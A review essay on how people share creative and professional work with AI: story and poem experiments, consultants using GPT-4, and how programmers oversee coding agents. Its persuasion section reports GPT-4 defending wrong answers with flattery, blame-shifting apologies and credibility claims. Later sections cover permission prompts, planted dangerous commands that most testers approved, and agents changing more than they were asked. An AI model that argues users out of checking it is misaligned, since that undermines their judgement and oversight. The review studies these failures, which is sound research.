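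Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, review both kinds of experiment and argue that the outcome depends on who takes part, in what proportions and how they are connected. They also discuss *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), in which networks split evenly between people and GPT-4o eventually produced more varied stories than networks of GPT-4o alone. But the coding and word-guessing studies got very different results even though both included chains in which people took about half the turns, so proportions alone explain little of the outcome.

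### One early turn or two later ones

A follow-up on story writing also suggests that the timing and type of human turns matter more than their number. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people either plan a story, write the draft, review it or revise it, while GPT-4 Turbo filled the other roles in the chain. Planners and writers had one turn per story, and reviewers and revisers had two.

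The team measured how much the stories differed from others written to the same prompt, on a scale where 0 means identical. All-AI stories averaged 0.19. Stories scored 0.36 when a human planned them in the first turn and AI did the rest. They scored only 0.21 when a human reviewer gave feedback in two turns, because the AI revisers mostly ignored the comments. Stories with human revisers differed most, at 0.40, since a reviser always took the last turn, but they also had the lowest average rating for creativity.

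Variety is a different measure from quality, and the reviewed stories had the highest average creativity rating, though the differences between the four roles were not statistically significant. More usefully for understanding engagement, reviewers felt they had contributed as much creatively as people in the other roles did. People can apparently take every turn the system offers and feel involved while having little effect on the story.

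### Whether better models would close the gap

Hu and colleagues ran most of their AI-led chains with GPT-5 between November 2025 and February 2026. They also tested two other models as instructor and selector: Gemini 3 Pro, which finished at 1.81, and Claude Opus 4.5, which finished at 2.25. Neither improved over the rounds, but Claude's score was more than halfway from GPT-5's to that of the human-led chains. All three models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a replication with models from late 2026.

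The nearest later test used much smaller models. In *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs*, Perlman, Beetham and colleagues (2026) had two versions of Qwen3.5 draw SVGs, look at the result and correct it over up to 20 steps. When the models copied a picture and could redraw it from scratch each time, the finished drawings were no closer to the target than a single attempt (0.704 on a similarity score in both cases), and the share of attempts that produced working code fell from 63% to 11%. But when the software restricted them to a small set of valid shapes, similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.62. Perlman and colleagues concluded that small models struggle to connect a visible fault with the code that caused it, though larger ones may not.

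Training can help with this weakness. In *RefineSVG* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), software compares the model's drawing with the target and produces a heat map of the differences, which the model uses to correct its code. After training on pairs of flawed and correct drawings, and then with rewards for close matches, the model outperformed existing systems. The model makes only one correction, so the result does not show whether its drawings would stay accurate over 15 rounds.

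But it does show that with a fixed, visible target, software can do much of the instructor's job by computing what is wrong. Hu and colleagues accept that specialised training might eliminate the human advantage in their task. They put more weight on GPT-5 starting level with people and then declining, because developers mostly try to improve the first attempt. Still, only repeating the experiment would show whether a newer model also declines.

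### Aims that form during the work

Human direction may matter even when the AI is capable, because people often start work without knowing exactly what they want and find out by seeing drafts. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that a person has to stay involved in such tasks however capable the AI becomes, because the aim does not fully exist until the person has reacted to something.

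They distinguish three ways an aim can take shape. It is *revealed* when a person already has a stable preference but needs to see examples before they can express it. It is *refined* when a vague wish becomes specific without changing direction, as when "a persuasive paper" comes to mean a clear and rigorous one. It is *constituted* when the work changes the person's standard. For example, someone asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and realises they want a quiet neighbourhood café instead.

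This argument cannot explain the results of Hu and colleagues. Their participants could see the target picture throughout, so they did not have to work out what they wanted, yet they still gave better directions than the AI. Their advantage was skill, which Fourati and colleagues agree may disappear as AI improves. The argument applies better to a programmer building something new, because there is no finished version that software could compare the work with.

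One objection is that a better AI could predict what the person would eventually want and deliver it at once. Fourati and colleagues reply that the person might reject the café if they had not first seen the modern coffee shops and found them cold. If the AI also gave reasons that persuaded the person, Fourati and colleagues would count this as the same process compressed into a single exchange. That reply makes their position hard to refute, because almost any successful persuasion would then count as human participation. It also leaves the person with little to do. Even if people must be involved at some point, it doesn't follow that they need regular turns.

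AI can also help aims to form. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, trained two small models on conversations with simulated users who had preferences they could not yet express. A user who wants "an animal" in a poem cannot answer a question about which breed of cat, but may recognise the idea of a pet on seeing a poem about a dog. The simulation added a preference to the user's list only when the AI asked about it directly or showed enough relevant examples, and it rewarded the AI for each one added:

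*reward = preferences discovered in this turn − penalty for a long response*

The trained models uncovered about 10% more preferences than the best alternatives, in conversations that were 32% shorter. In a test with 75 people, users were more satisfied and finished writing tasks sooner. Offering concrete options worked better than asking questions, because people often could not answer them. But the simulated users had fixed hidden preferences, so the training covered discovering users' aims but not handling real changes of mind.

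Fourati and colleagues warn that when an AI helps people find out what they want, they may adopt its suggestions and later take them for their own preferences. To test this, the researchers propose giving people with similar starting aims different sequences of suggestions and checking whether they end up with different goals. If they do, an AI's suggestions could influence the instructions in a chain even when a person writes all of them.

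## Writing with the AI or editing its draft

The people in the coding chains influenced a drawing only by giving instructions and making choices. In writing, a person can also produce the work themselves, and how much of it they do can depend on the software. The AI may write a draft for the person to edit, the two may take turns adding text, or the AI may ask questions while the person writes.

All three designs give the person regular turns, but the person does different work in each. An editor starts from a finished text and may anchor on it. Someone who adds the next line has to respond to the existing text and invent something. Someone who answers a question has to supply the content.

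### Editing an AI's poem

*Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration* (McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys, 2024) reports two experiments on poetry. In the first, some people wrote a poem alone, while others received a poem from an AI and revised it with editing tools. People were most creative when they wrote alone.

The second experiment compared editing with co-creating, in which the person and the AI composed the poem together. The deficit disappeared when people co-created. *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students* (Hwang and Wu, 2025) gives the main figures, including experts' ratings of the poems and people's *creative self-efficacy*, or belief in their own creative ability.

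| | Edited the AI's poem | Composed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' creativity score | 12.53 | 14.70 |
| Creative self-efficacy | 3.74 | 4.62 |

McGuire and colleagues think that co-creating made people more confident and that this confidence improved their poems. They tested the idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

*indirect effect = effect of co-creating on self-efficacy × effect of self-efficacy on the poem's score*

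The estimated effect through self-efficacy was 0.78, with a plausible range from 0.16 to 1.68. If it is in the same units as the experts' scores, self-efficacy accounts for about a third of the 2.17-point gap, but the true share could be under a tenth or over three quarters. The direction of causation is also uncertain because the experiment assigned people's roles but not their confidence, and writing a good poem may have made people feel more capable.

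*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from this work, that the role people think they are playing matters as much as what they actually do. The experiments don't establish this, because editors and co-creators also did different work. A better test would give everyone the same task and vary only the description of their role. The experiments also found only that co-creating removed a disadvantage of using AI, not that it made people more creative than they would have been alone.

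### An AI that rewrites, suggests or asks

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared several designs at once. They randomly assigned people to five groups and analysed results from 486. Everyone had to invent a new use for a car feature, such as a camera or a speaker, and four of the groups had help from GPT-4.1:

- **Model-led:** The person described an idea in ten words or fewer. The AI rewrote it to make it more original and useful, and the person could edit the result.
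- **Suggestion mode:** The AI offered three alternative ideas, then three ways to develop the idea further. The person did the rewriting.
- **Question mode:** The first stage produced three alternative ideas, with the AI supplying facts about car parts and analogies from other fields. The person chose one, and the AI asked questions to help them develop it.
- **Ordinary chatbot:** People used GPT-4.1 as they liked and could copy its text.
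- **No AI:** People developed their ideas alone.

Maier and colleagues call the suggestion and question modes "human-led". Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated every idea for originality and usefulness, and the average of these ratings was its quality score. To measure diversity, software converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared it with the rest of the group's ideas:

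*diversity = 1 − cosine similarity between an idea and the average of the group's other ideas*

A higher number means that an idea was less like the others. Participants also rated their mental effort from 0 to 100 and their sense of ownership from 1 to 7, with items such as whether they had contributed substantially to the idea.

| | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
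| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Question mode | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestion mode | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Letting the AI rewrite an idea produced the best ideas on average, 0.55 standard deviations above those of people without AI. But these ideas were the most alike, and people felt less ownership of their ideas than those without AI did. The question mode avoided much of this trade-off, though it required considerably more effort. It raised quality by 0.36 standard deviations over no AI and beat the model-led mode by 0.76 on diversity and 0.57 on ownership.

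The suggestion mode took nearly as much effort as the question mode, yet its ideas were not significantly better than those of people without AI, so putting the person in charge was not enough to improve the result. Maier and colleagues suspect that a fully worked-out suggestion narrows people's thinking, while an open question leaves room for their own ideas.

The paper describes the question mode as preserving ownership. People in this mode felt more ownership than those in the other AI groups, but less than people without AI (5.71 versus 6.11). The low ownership in the model-led group was partly due to the study's design, because the ten-word limit ensured that the AI would do most of the writing.

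#### What people did with their turns

Maier and colleagues also examined 20 conversations from each AI group. In the model-led sample, 90% of people accepted the AI's rewrite without developing it further. In the suggestion-mode sample, 25% added nothing and 55% made only minor additions, usually details the AI had already proposed. Everyone in the question-mode sample developed their idea substantially, and 40% also added something new. One person first proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the AI mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared, the person turned the idea into a system for detecting threats.

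The 90% figure may reflect passive deference, or people may have read the rewrites and agreed with them, since the rewrites were good by the experts' standards. The task had no right or wrong answers, so we can't distinguish these explanations by testing whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

The answers in the question mode were deeper partly because the design makes people type something in response. This may be why the design works. But each participant developed only one idea, and people might answer less thoughtfully if an AI questioned them about every paragraph they wrote for a month.

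#### More turns, less ownership

In a second experiment, 640 people thought of a product for university students that would cost less than £40, and 320 students rated the results. This time every group started from an idea of up to 15 words. The question mode and the one-step AI rewrite both raised quality by about half a standard deviation compared with no AI. People again felt more ownership in the question mode than after a one-step rewrite (by 0.49 standard deviations), so the tighter word limit cannot explain all of the original gap.

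The results on diversity were less consistent. The suggestion mode produced far more varied ideas than the one-step rewrite, a difference that had not been clear before, and the ordinary chatbot produced more varied ideas than the question mode. The quality ratings also didn't closely match students' interest in buying the products. Students were no keener to buy products the AI had rewritten in one step (2.24) than products people had invented without AI (2.34), while products from the question mode scored 2.51.

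The second experiment added a group in which the AI led over several steps. People chose among the AI's suggestions, chose again among ways to develop them, and could edit the final version. They had more turns than people who got a single rewrite, but felt much less ownership. Ownership in the question mode was 1.33 standard deviations higher than in this group, and 0.49 higher than in the one-step rewrite group. Repeatedly choosing among the AI's suggestions seems to have made people feel less like the idea's author than having it rewritten once.

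### Questions compared with sentence completion

Having the AI ask questions also preserved ownership in more personal writing. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, had 401 people write about things they were grateful for, either as a private reflection or as a letter. For about half of them, GPT-4o asked an open question when they requested one or had not typed for 20 seconds. For the others, when they paused for about one second, it suggested how to continue the sentence, and they could insert the words by pressing a key.

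People felt more ownership of their text when the AI asked questions than when it suggested sentence completions. They rated the completions as easier to use, although some felt interrupted by them. Others didn't notice the questions. People who accepted more completions reported less ownership and control but a better experience of the software.

Ease of use therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much of the writing a person does. The completions also appeared much sooner than the questions, and inside the document, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offering text instead of questions. Questions can't make people think if they go unnoticed, so software that asks them has to make them prominent without annoying the writer.

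### When the AI plans as well as writes

Maier and colleagues found that handing the rewriting to the AI improved quality. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, found that handing over nearly everything could reduce it. In their experiment, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI and, on the next day of the study, another with ChatGPT 3.5. For the second story they followed one of three designs:

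- **Human Confirmation:** The AI supplied the idea, the outline, the draft and the edits, and the student accepted or rejected its work.
- **Human Creativity:** The student came up with the idea and outline alone, then the AI drafted and edited.
- **Copilot:** The student and the AI worked together at every stage.

Four people rated each story on a seven-point scale. Between the first story and the second, overall quality changed by 0.43 points less under Human Confirmation than under Copilot. The gap between Human Confirmation and Human Creativity was 0.27 points and not statistically significant. Students who had written well on their own did worse under Human Confirmation than under the other designs, perhaps because approving text gave them little chance to use their skill.

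Students who mainly approved the AI's work also rated the process as less flexible than writing alone, at an average of 4.31 out of 7 compared with 5.10. In their written reflections they expressed less pride in the story, and one described feeling "super removed from the content". The three designs took about the same total time, so these students gave up control without finishing faster than the others.

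Stories were most alike under Human Confirmation, with an average similarity of 0.779. The average was 0.743 under Copilot, 0.710 under Human Creativity and 0.647 without AI. Li, Hu and colleagues also found that stories varied more when people planned them.

Several differences could explain why the AI's lead raised quality in one experiment and lowered it in the other. Maier and colleagues let people supply the original idea and used a stronger model to expand it into a short description. Hosanagar and Ahn told students in the Human Confirmation group not to offer any ideas, and a much weaker model had to keep a story interesting and coherent for 1,000 words. A current model might well remove the loss of quality. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the loss of satisfaction to last longer, because they think it comes from a desire to exercise judgement, but only a replication with newer models could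 show whether it does.

### Starting the text and sharing the page

Some smaller studies suggest that who writes first matters. In *Whodunit?*, Sharma and Mehler (2025) had 60 participants work on professional emails or creative stories, and compared people who began the text themselves with people who started from an AI draft. Those who wrote first felt more ownership and often felt more creative and confident, but they were no more willing to accept the technology.

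*PeerPen* (2026) reports similar comments from users of a tool that helps people write replies in online mental health support. Two said they had mostly cleaned up the AI's text, and one of them thought it would have been better to write first and let the AI refine their draft. A third, who preferred that order, described the effort as about 50-50 and felt secure in owning the reply. The paper suggests that the order of contributions matters more than their proportion, though this rests on a few interviews.

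The layout of the software may also affect how much people write. Ocampo, Bown and Grace, in *Beyond chat*, asked 23 visitors to a Sydney museum to write a short science fiction story with an AI. Twelve had only a chat window, and the other 11 also had a shared document that both they and the AI could edit. People with the shared document more often said that the story contained their own words. People in the chat group tended to describe themselves as supplying ideas and instructions. One compared the process to "giving the recipe of a cake to someone and letting it do it".

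The differences in the survey ratings were not statistically significant, and the team relied on what people said about their contributions. A second study with 25 people used a better version of the shared document but had no chat-only group. The design is sensible because people can add a sentence more easily when they can edit the document themselves, but these studies are too small to show how much it helps.

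Strict turns may get in the way of someone who knows what they want. In *LACE* (Huang, Ning and Cheng, 2025), 21 people made images in Photoshop. In two arrangements they took turns with the AI, and in a third they could keep editing while it generated suggestions in the background. They felt significantly more ownership in the third, but preferred turns when they lacked a clear idea and needed a starting point from the AI. However, the third arrangement also let people combine turns with parallel work and keep the parts they liked as separate layers, so the lower scores for the other two may not be due to turn-taking itself.

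### Strict turns with a human or an AI

In most of these experiments, the person worked with an AI or alone. In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026) also compared an AI partner with a human one. They adapted a standard creativity test in which people think of unusual uses for an everyday object, here a book, a fork or a tin can.

Each of 62 students completed three four-minute sessions in random order, one with another person, one with GPT-4, and one reading a fixed list of ideas. After each session they wrote down the best uses it had inspired, and online raters scored these for originality from 1 to 5. To make the two partners as comparable as possible, the researchers gave them the same chat window and nearly the same instructions, and had GPT-4 offer one idea per turn in a single sentence. The students knew which partner was the AI.

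Originality was 0.11 points lower with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hemmatian and colleagues call the two statistically equivalent because their test ruled out a gap of more than about a third of a point. That margin is too loose here, because reading a list of highly creative human ideas instead of one from GPT-4 raised originality by only 0.23 points, and the test could have missed a difference larger than 0.23.

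The result most relevant to engagement is that students who said they left the effort to a human partner produced ideas that were less original (a correlation of −0.50, from 20 people). With GPT-4, the correlation was slightly in the opposite direction but too uncertain to interpret. Hemmatian and colleagues suggest that forced turns may have helped, since the software made the student and GPT-4 alternate strictly, while human pairs could take turns as they liked.

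The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the type of partner and the rule about turns changed together. Strict alternation does stop one partner from doing all the talking, but isolating its effect would require testing an AI partner without forced turns or human pairs with them. Results also varied with motivation. Students who scored high on a measure of drive were 0.25 points more original with GPT-4 than after reading a list. Less driven students gained no clear benefit from GPT-4 and did worse with a human partner than with a list.

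### Whether ownership shows engagement

Many of these studies use ownership as a sign that people were involved, but fewer recorded what people contributed. Maier and colleagues kept the ideas from before and after the AI's help and coded some of the conversations. Bui and colleagues logged how many suggestions people accepted. Hemmatian and colleagues recorded every turn, but their finding about people who left the effort to a partner comes from a questionnaire. Hosanagar and Ahn collected the full chat histories, but mostly used students' own accounts to establish who had supplied the ideas. Sharma and Mehler, *PeerPen*, Ocampo and colleagues, and the *LACE* experiment all measured ownership through self-reports.

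People can feel more ownership of a text even when AI wrote more of it. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write an email without AI, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions, in varying order. Participants' sense of ownership was about 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale when they wrote with AI. For half of them, the AI imitated a sample of their earlier writing. This group felt 0.43 points more ownership than the others, even though the share of AI text in their documents was about five percentage points higher.

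The experiments by Maier and colleagues suggest the same. In the conversations they coded, people who developed their ideas more deeply did not feel significantly more ownership, and mental effort explained only 3% of the variation in ownership across all participants. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment in which people felt little ownership of postcards that an AI had written entirely, but did not name the AI as the author.

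A defender of the measure could reply that the feeling matters because it affects what people do. Someone who doesn't regard a text as theirs may have less reason to revise it, check its facts or take the blame for its mistakes. The second study by Ocampo and colleagues offers a hint of this. One participant strongly agreed that the AI had done most of the work and complained that "the writing was not very good", although they could have changed it in the shared document.

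The reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Contributing little may itself reduce people's sense of ownership, which would produce the same pattern even if ownership had no effect on revision. Zhang and colleagues offer better evidence because they deliberately raised ownership by personalising the AI's suggestions, yet people who received these suggestions accepted more of the AI's text. The suggestions may have needed less revision because they already sounded like the writer, but they could still contain false claims.

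A direct test would give two groups the same AI draft, raise one group's sense of ownership, and count the planted errors each group corrected. The essay-writing study in which groups swapped conditions instead examines what people can do when they no longer have the AI. Until someone runs that direct test, a high ownership score is weak evidence that a person has judged the text, especially when the software imitates their style.

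## Consultants and programmers who set their own share of the work

At work, people usually decide for themselves how to divide a task with an AI. A consultant can ask a chatbot a single question or paste in the whole assignment. A programmer can approve every step a coding agent takes or come back when it has finished. The chess players also chose their role, but the software made them do so before every move. Without that requirement, people can fall into a habit and never reconsider it.

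### Three ways of using the same chatbot

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 however they liked. Each consultant received interview notes and business data on three brands of a fictional company, and wrote a memo telling the chief executive which brand to invest in. The researchers recorded nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI and interviewed participants afterwards. The full research team (Steven Randazzo et al.) had published a working paper on the experiment in December 2025.

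The consultants fell into three groups. The largest, which the team calls *cyborgs*, went back and forth with the AI throughout the task, breaking the work into steps, supplying more data, questioning its answers and asking it to check them. *Centaurs* did the core analysis themselves and used the AI for particular jobs, such as explaining a method or polishing their text. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. *Self-automators* copied all the data into one or two prompts and used what came back. 44% of them changed nothing in the AI's output, and the rest made only superficial edits.

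The team distinguishes the styles by who decided what to do and who decided how to do it.

| | Share of consultants | Who decided what to do | Who decided how | Accuracy of recommendation | Persuasiveness of memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Person | Largely the AI | Below centaurs | About equal to centaurs |
| Centaurs | 14% | Person | Person | Highest | About equal to cyborgs |
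| Self-automators | 27% | AI | AI | Below centaurs | Lowest |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

No consultant let the AI decide what to do while keeping control of how to do it. The chess players did something close to this whenever they took the hand role. People will accept direction from an AI when a game offers this as a role, but the consultants did not choose it on their own.

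Self-automation may be more common in ordinary offices than among these consultants. They were diligent, motivated and aware that researchers were studying them, co-author Hila Lifshitz pointed out in Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*.

#### Accuracy and skills

The researchers had decided which brand was the correct choice, so the centaurs' higher accuracy is a measured result. But only about 34 people were centaurs, and they had chosen that style themselves. Consultants who were already good at this kind of analysis may have been more likely both to do it by hand and to get it right. Doing the analysis by hand also helped because GPT-4 sometimes confidently recommended the wrong brand. If the model had nearly always picked the right one, self-automators might have been the most accurate group.

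The claims about skills are less certain because they are inferred from a single task, partly through the interviews. Candelon and colleagues report that centaurs deepened their business expertise, cyborgs learned how to work with AI, and self-automators gained neither kind of skill. But someone who asks for the compound growth formula, for example, may or may not remember it after the task.

Candelon and colleagues also warn companies against using edit rates or acceptance rates to measure engagement. Such data can look the same for a self-automator who accepts the first answer and a cyborg who accepts the twentieth after arguing over the previous nineteen.

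### Challenging an AI that keeps arguing

Arguing with the AI did not always protect the cyborgs. Some asked it to check its own work and then accepted its confident justification of a wrong answer. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, from the same research group, examines this problem. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the study covered 4,339 prompts and followed 72 consultants who tried to verify GPT-4's answers on the brand task. They were probably among the 244, since Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, attributes the finding to the larger experiment.

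GPT-4's replies tended to escalate as a consultant kept pressing:

1. After the first challenge, it produced more statistics and analysis in support of its original conclusion.
2. If the consultant pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion.
3. If the consultant still objected, it drew on a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own credibility, more detailed reasoning and talk of partnership.

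Some of the apologies shifted the blame. One continued, "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

These replies can wear down a careful person because checking takes much more effort than arguing. A consultant who doubts one figure may get several new ones, each of which takes GPT-4 seconds to write and the consultant minutes to verify. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, this much unrequested data could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgement. An apology can also make the AI seem to have reconsidered when its conclusion is unchanged. The new arguments come from the same system as the first answer, so they are not independent evidence, though they may feel like it. The consultant also has a memo to submit, and agreeing is the quickest way to finish it.

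The result seems to conflict with that of Lopez and colleagues, who talked GPT-4o out of correct diagnoses almost as easily as wrong ones. But the two studies used different models and different kinds of challenge. The scripted doctors argued for a specific alternative, while the consultants often just asked for clarification or justification, which invites the AI to defend its answer. In both studies, the AI's response to a challenge was a poor guide to whether its first answer was right.

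Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case has a single correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend their approach against a professor. The first objection limits how far the findings apply to current models. The second is more serious, because if the choice of brand was debatable, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable view. The study also had no group of consultants who received neutral replies, so it can't show how many would have reached a better answer without the persuasion.

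The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat, as the consultant with the spreadsheet did. They also suggest that companies run a second AI to criticise the first one's output. The second AI doesn't get tired, but it may make some of the same mistakes, and the person still has to decide which one to believe.

### How programmers' habits change with experience

The consultants did only one task, but coding agents leave records of the same people's work over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records from Claude Code, the company's own agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

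People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasted from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user.

The median turn took about 45 seconds, so a programmer could easily have watched most turns from start to finish. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

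#### Why the agent stops and why people stop it

On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The table lists only the common reasons, so neither column adds up to 100%.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
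|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had frozen or was overdoing the task | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
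| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude stopped to offer a choice of approaches, the user could set the direction. Setting the direction was the most valuable human contribution in Hu and colleagues' coding chains. Only 11% of Claude's stops were for simple approval. But Anthropic notes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask when it should.

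*SWE-chat*, the collection of real coding sessions from open-source developers, found by contrast that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, although about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Both findings could be right. People interrupted agents in only 4.5% of turns in that collection, so an agent could ask more often than people interrupt and still ask rarely.

### Whether interruptions show active monitoring

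Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a sign that users change strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the higher interruption rate as evidence of "some form of active monitoring" and concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

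Some experienced users must be watching, because nobody can interrupt an agent they are ignoring. But the interruption rate does not show how many mistakes they let through. Suppose two programmers each have 100 turns, 20 of which contain a mistake, and each interrupts nine times. One stops nine mistakes and misses 11, while the other interrupts mostly because the agent is slow, and stops only two mistakes and misses 18. This is a practical concern, because only about a third of the interruptions in Anthropic's list of reasons were to supply context or corrections.

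The rise in interruptions may also partly reflect a change in the available controls. Someone who approves actions one at a time can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, but with automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting. Some interruptions may therefore replace refusals, without people catching more mistakes. And if experienced users give the agent longer tasks, each turn allows more time for an interruption, so the rate per turn could rise even if people interrupted no more often per hour.

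The experienced users may also be different people from the beginners. The data on automatic approval and interruptions covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, a person had to start about five a day. Many beginners will never use the agent that heavily, and people who disliked supervising it may have left. To find out whether experience changes how people behave, Anthropic would need to follow the same users from their first session.

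Anthropic acknowledges some of these problems, noting that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Among its own employees, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions can fall because the agent improves or rise because the tasks get harder, so a change in their number alone doesn't show how closely people were paying attention.

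#### Objecting after the agent has finished

In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back after the agent had stopped about ten times as often as they interrupted it. They did so in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The most common type of user was what the researchers call an "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail.

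This is better evidence of engagement than the interruption rate, though some of it requires little judgement. A user can report a failure by pasting in an error message they don't understand. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 coding sessions. Developers kept managing the agent's behaviour while handing it work such as understanding and validating the code. A person can therefore give many instructions while relying on the agent to judge whether the result is correct.

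The share of *SWE-chat* sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the saved code grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the agent's work was better or because users checked it less closely. Code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves, which is a reason to suspect that users were missing problems. But the difference may also partly reflect the kinds of projects people use agents for in this way.

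### Permission prompts and planted dangers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude's requests for permission to carry out an action, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for the work.

Most commands are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that programmers are careless. The contrast with plans is more informative. Programmers can judge a plan by what they want, without working out what an unfamiliar command does. They also see the plan before the work begins, when changes are easy to make. Still, rejecting a plan may only mean asking for something different, so the 39% figure does not measure how many faulty plans people caught.

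Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous actions by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

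If the testers approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approved requests in general, their discrimination was about 0.97 − 0.86 = 0.11. After 50 requests it was about 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02, which is very close to passive deference. This estimate is rough because it combines two groups of people and assumes that nearly all ordinary requests were safe.

The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own projects, since a dangerous command could not destroy anything they cared about. The decline during a session may also exaggerate the effect of repetition, if people who approved requests without reading them got through more requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic safety check. But the difference between 13.6% and careful review is so large that these problems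 seem unlikely to explain all of it.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. Willison still wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well the automatic check resists attacks.

The experiment supports part of Anthropic's earlier argument, that requiring approval for every action does not ensure oversight. It does not show that the experienced users' alternative works better. To test that, researchers would have to plant mistakes in sessions with automatic approval and count how many people stop the agent in time.

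#### Careful about code, less careful about actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss harmful actions, because an agent may delete data or read a secret key while producing code that looks good.

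Some of these approvals may be sensible. A request to read an ordinary project file hardly needs close attention, and the 61% includes anyone who was casual about a single type of action. Surprisingly, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more requests, which would explain the pattern even if knowing about incidents doesn't make people careless.

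Developers mostly said that agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. They stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. How much freedom they gave agents depended much more on the developer than on the activity. This suggests that personal habit matters more than the type of work, although the survey relied on developers' descriptions of their own behaviour.

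When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, over half of the answers went beyond reliability to include limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo it. An undo function limits the damage from missed mistakes, much as the exact score in the word-guessing game protected the group from a bad turn.

### Reviewing the finished work

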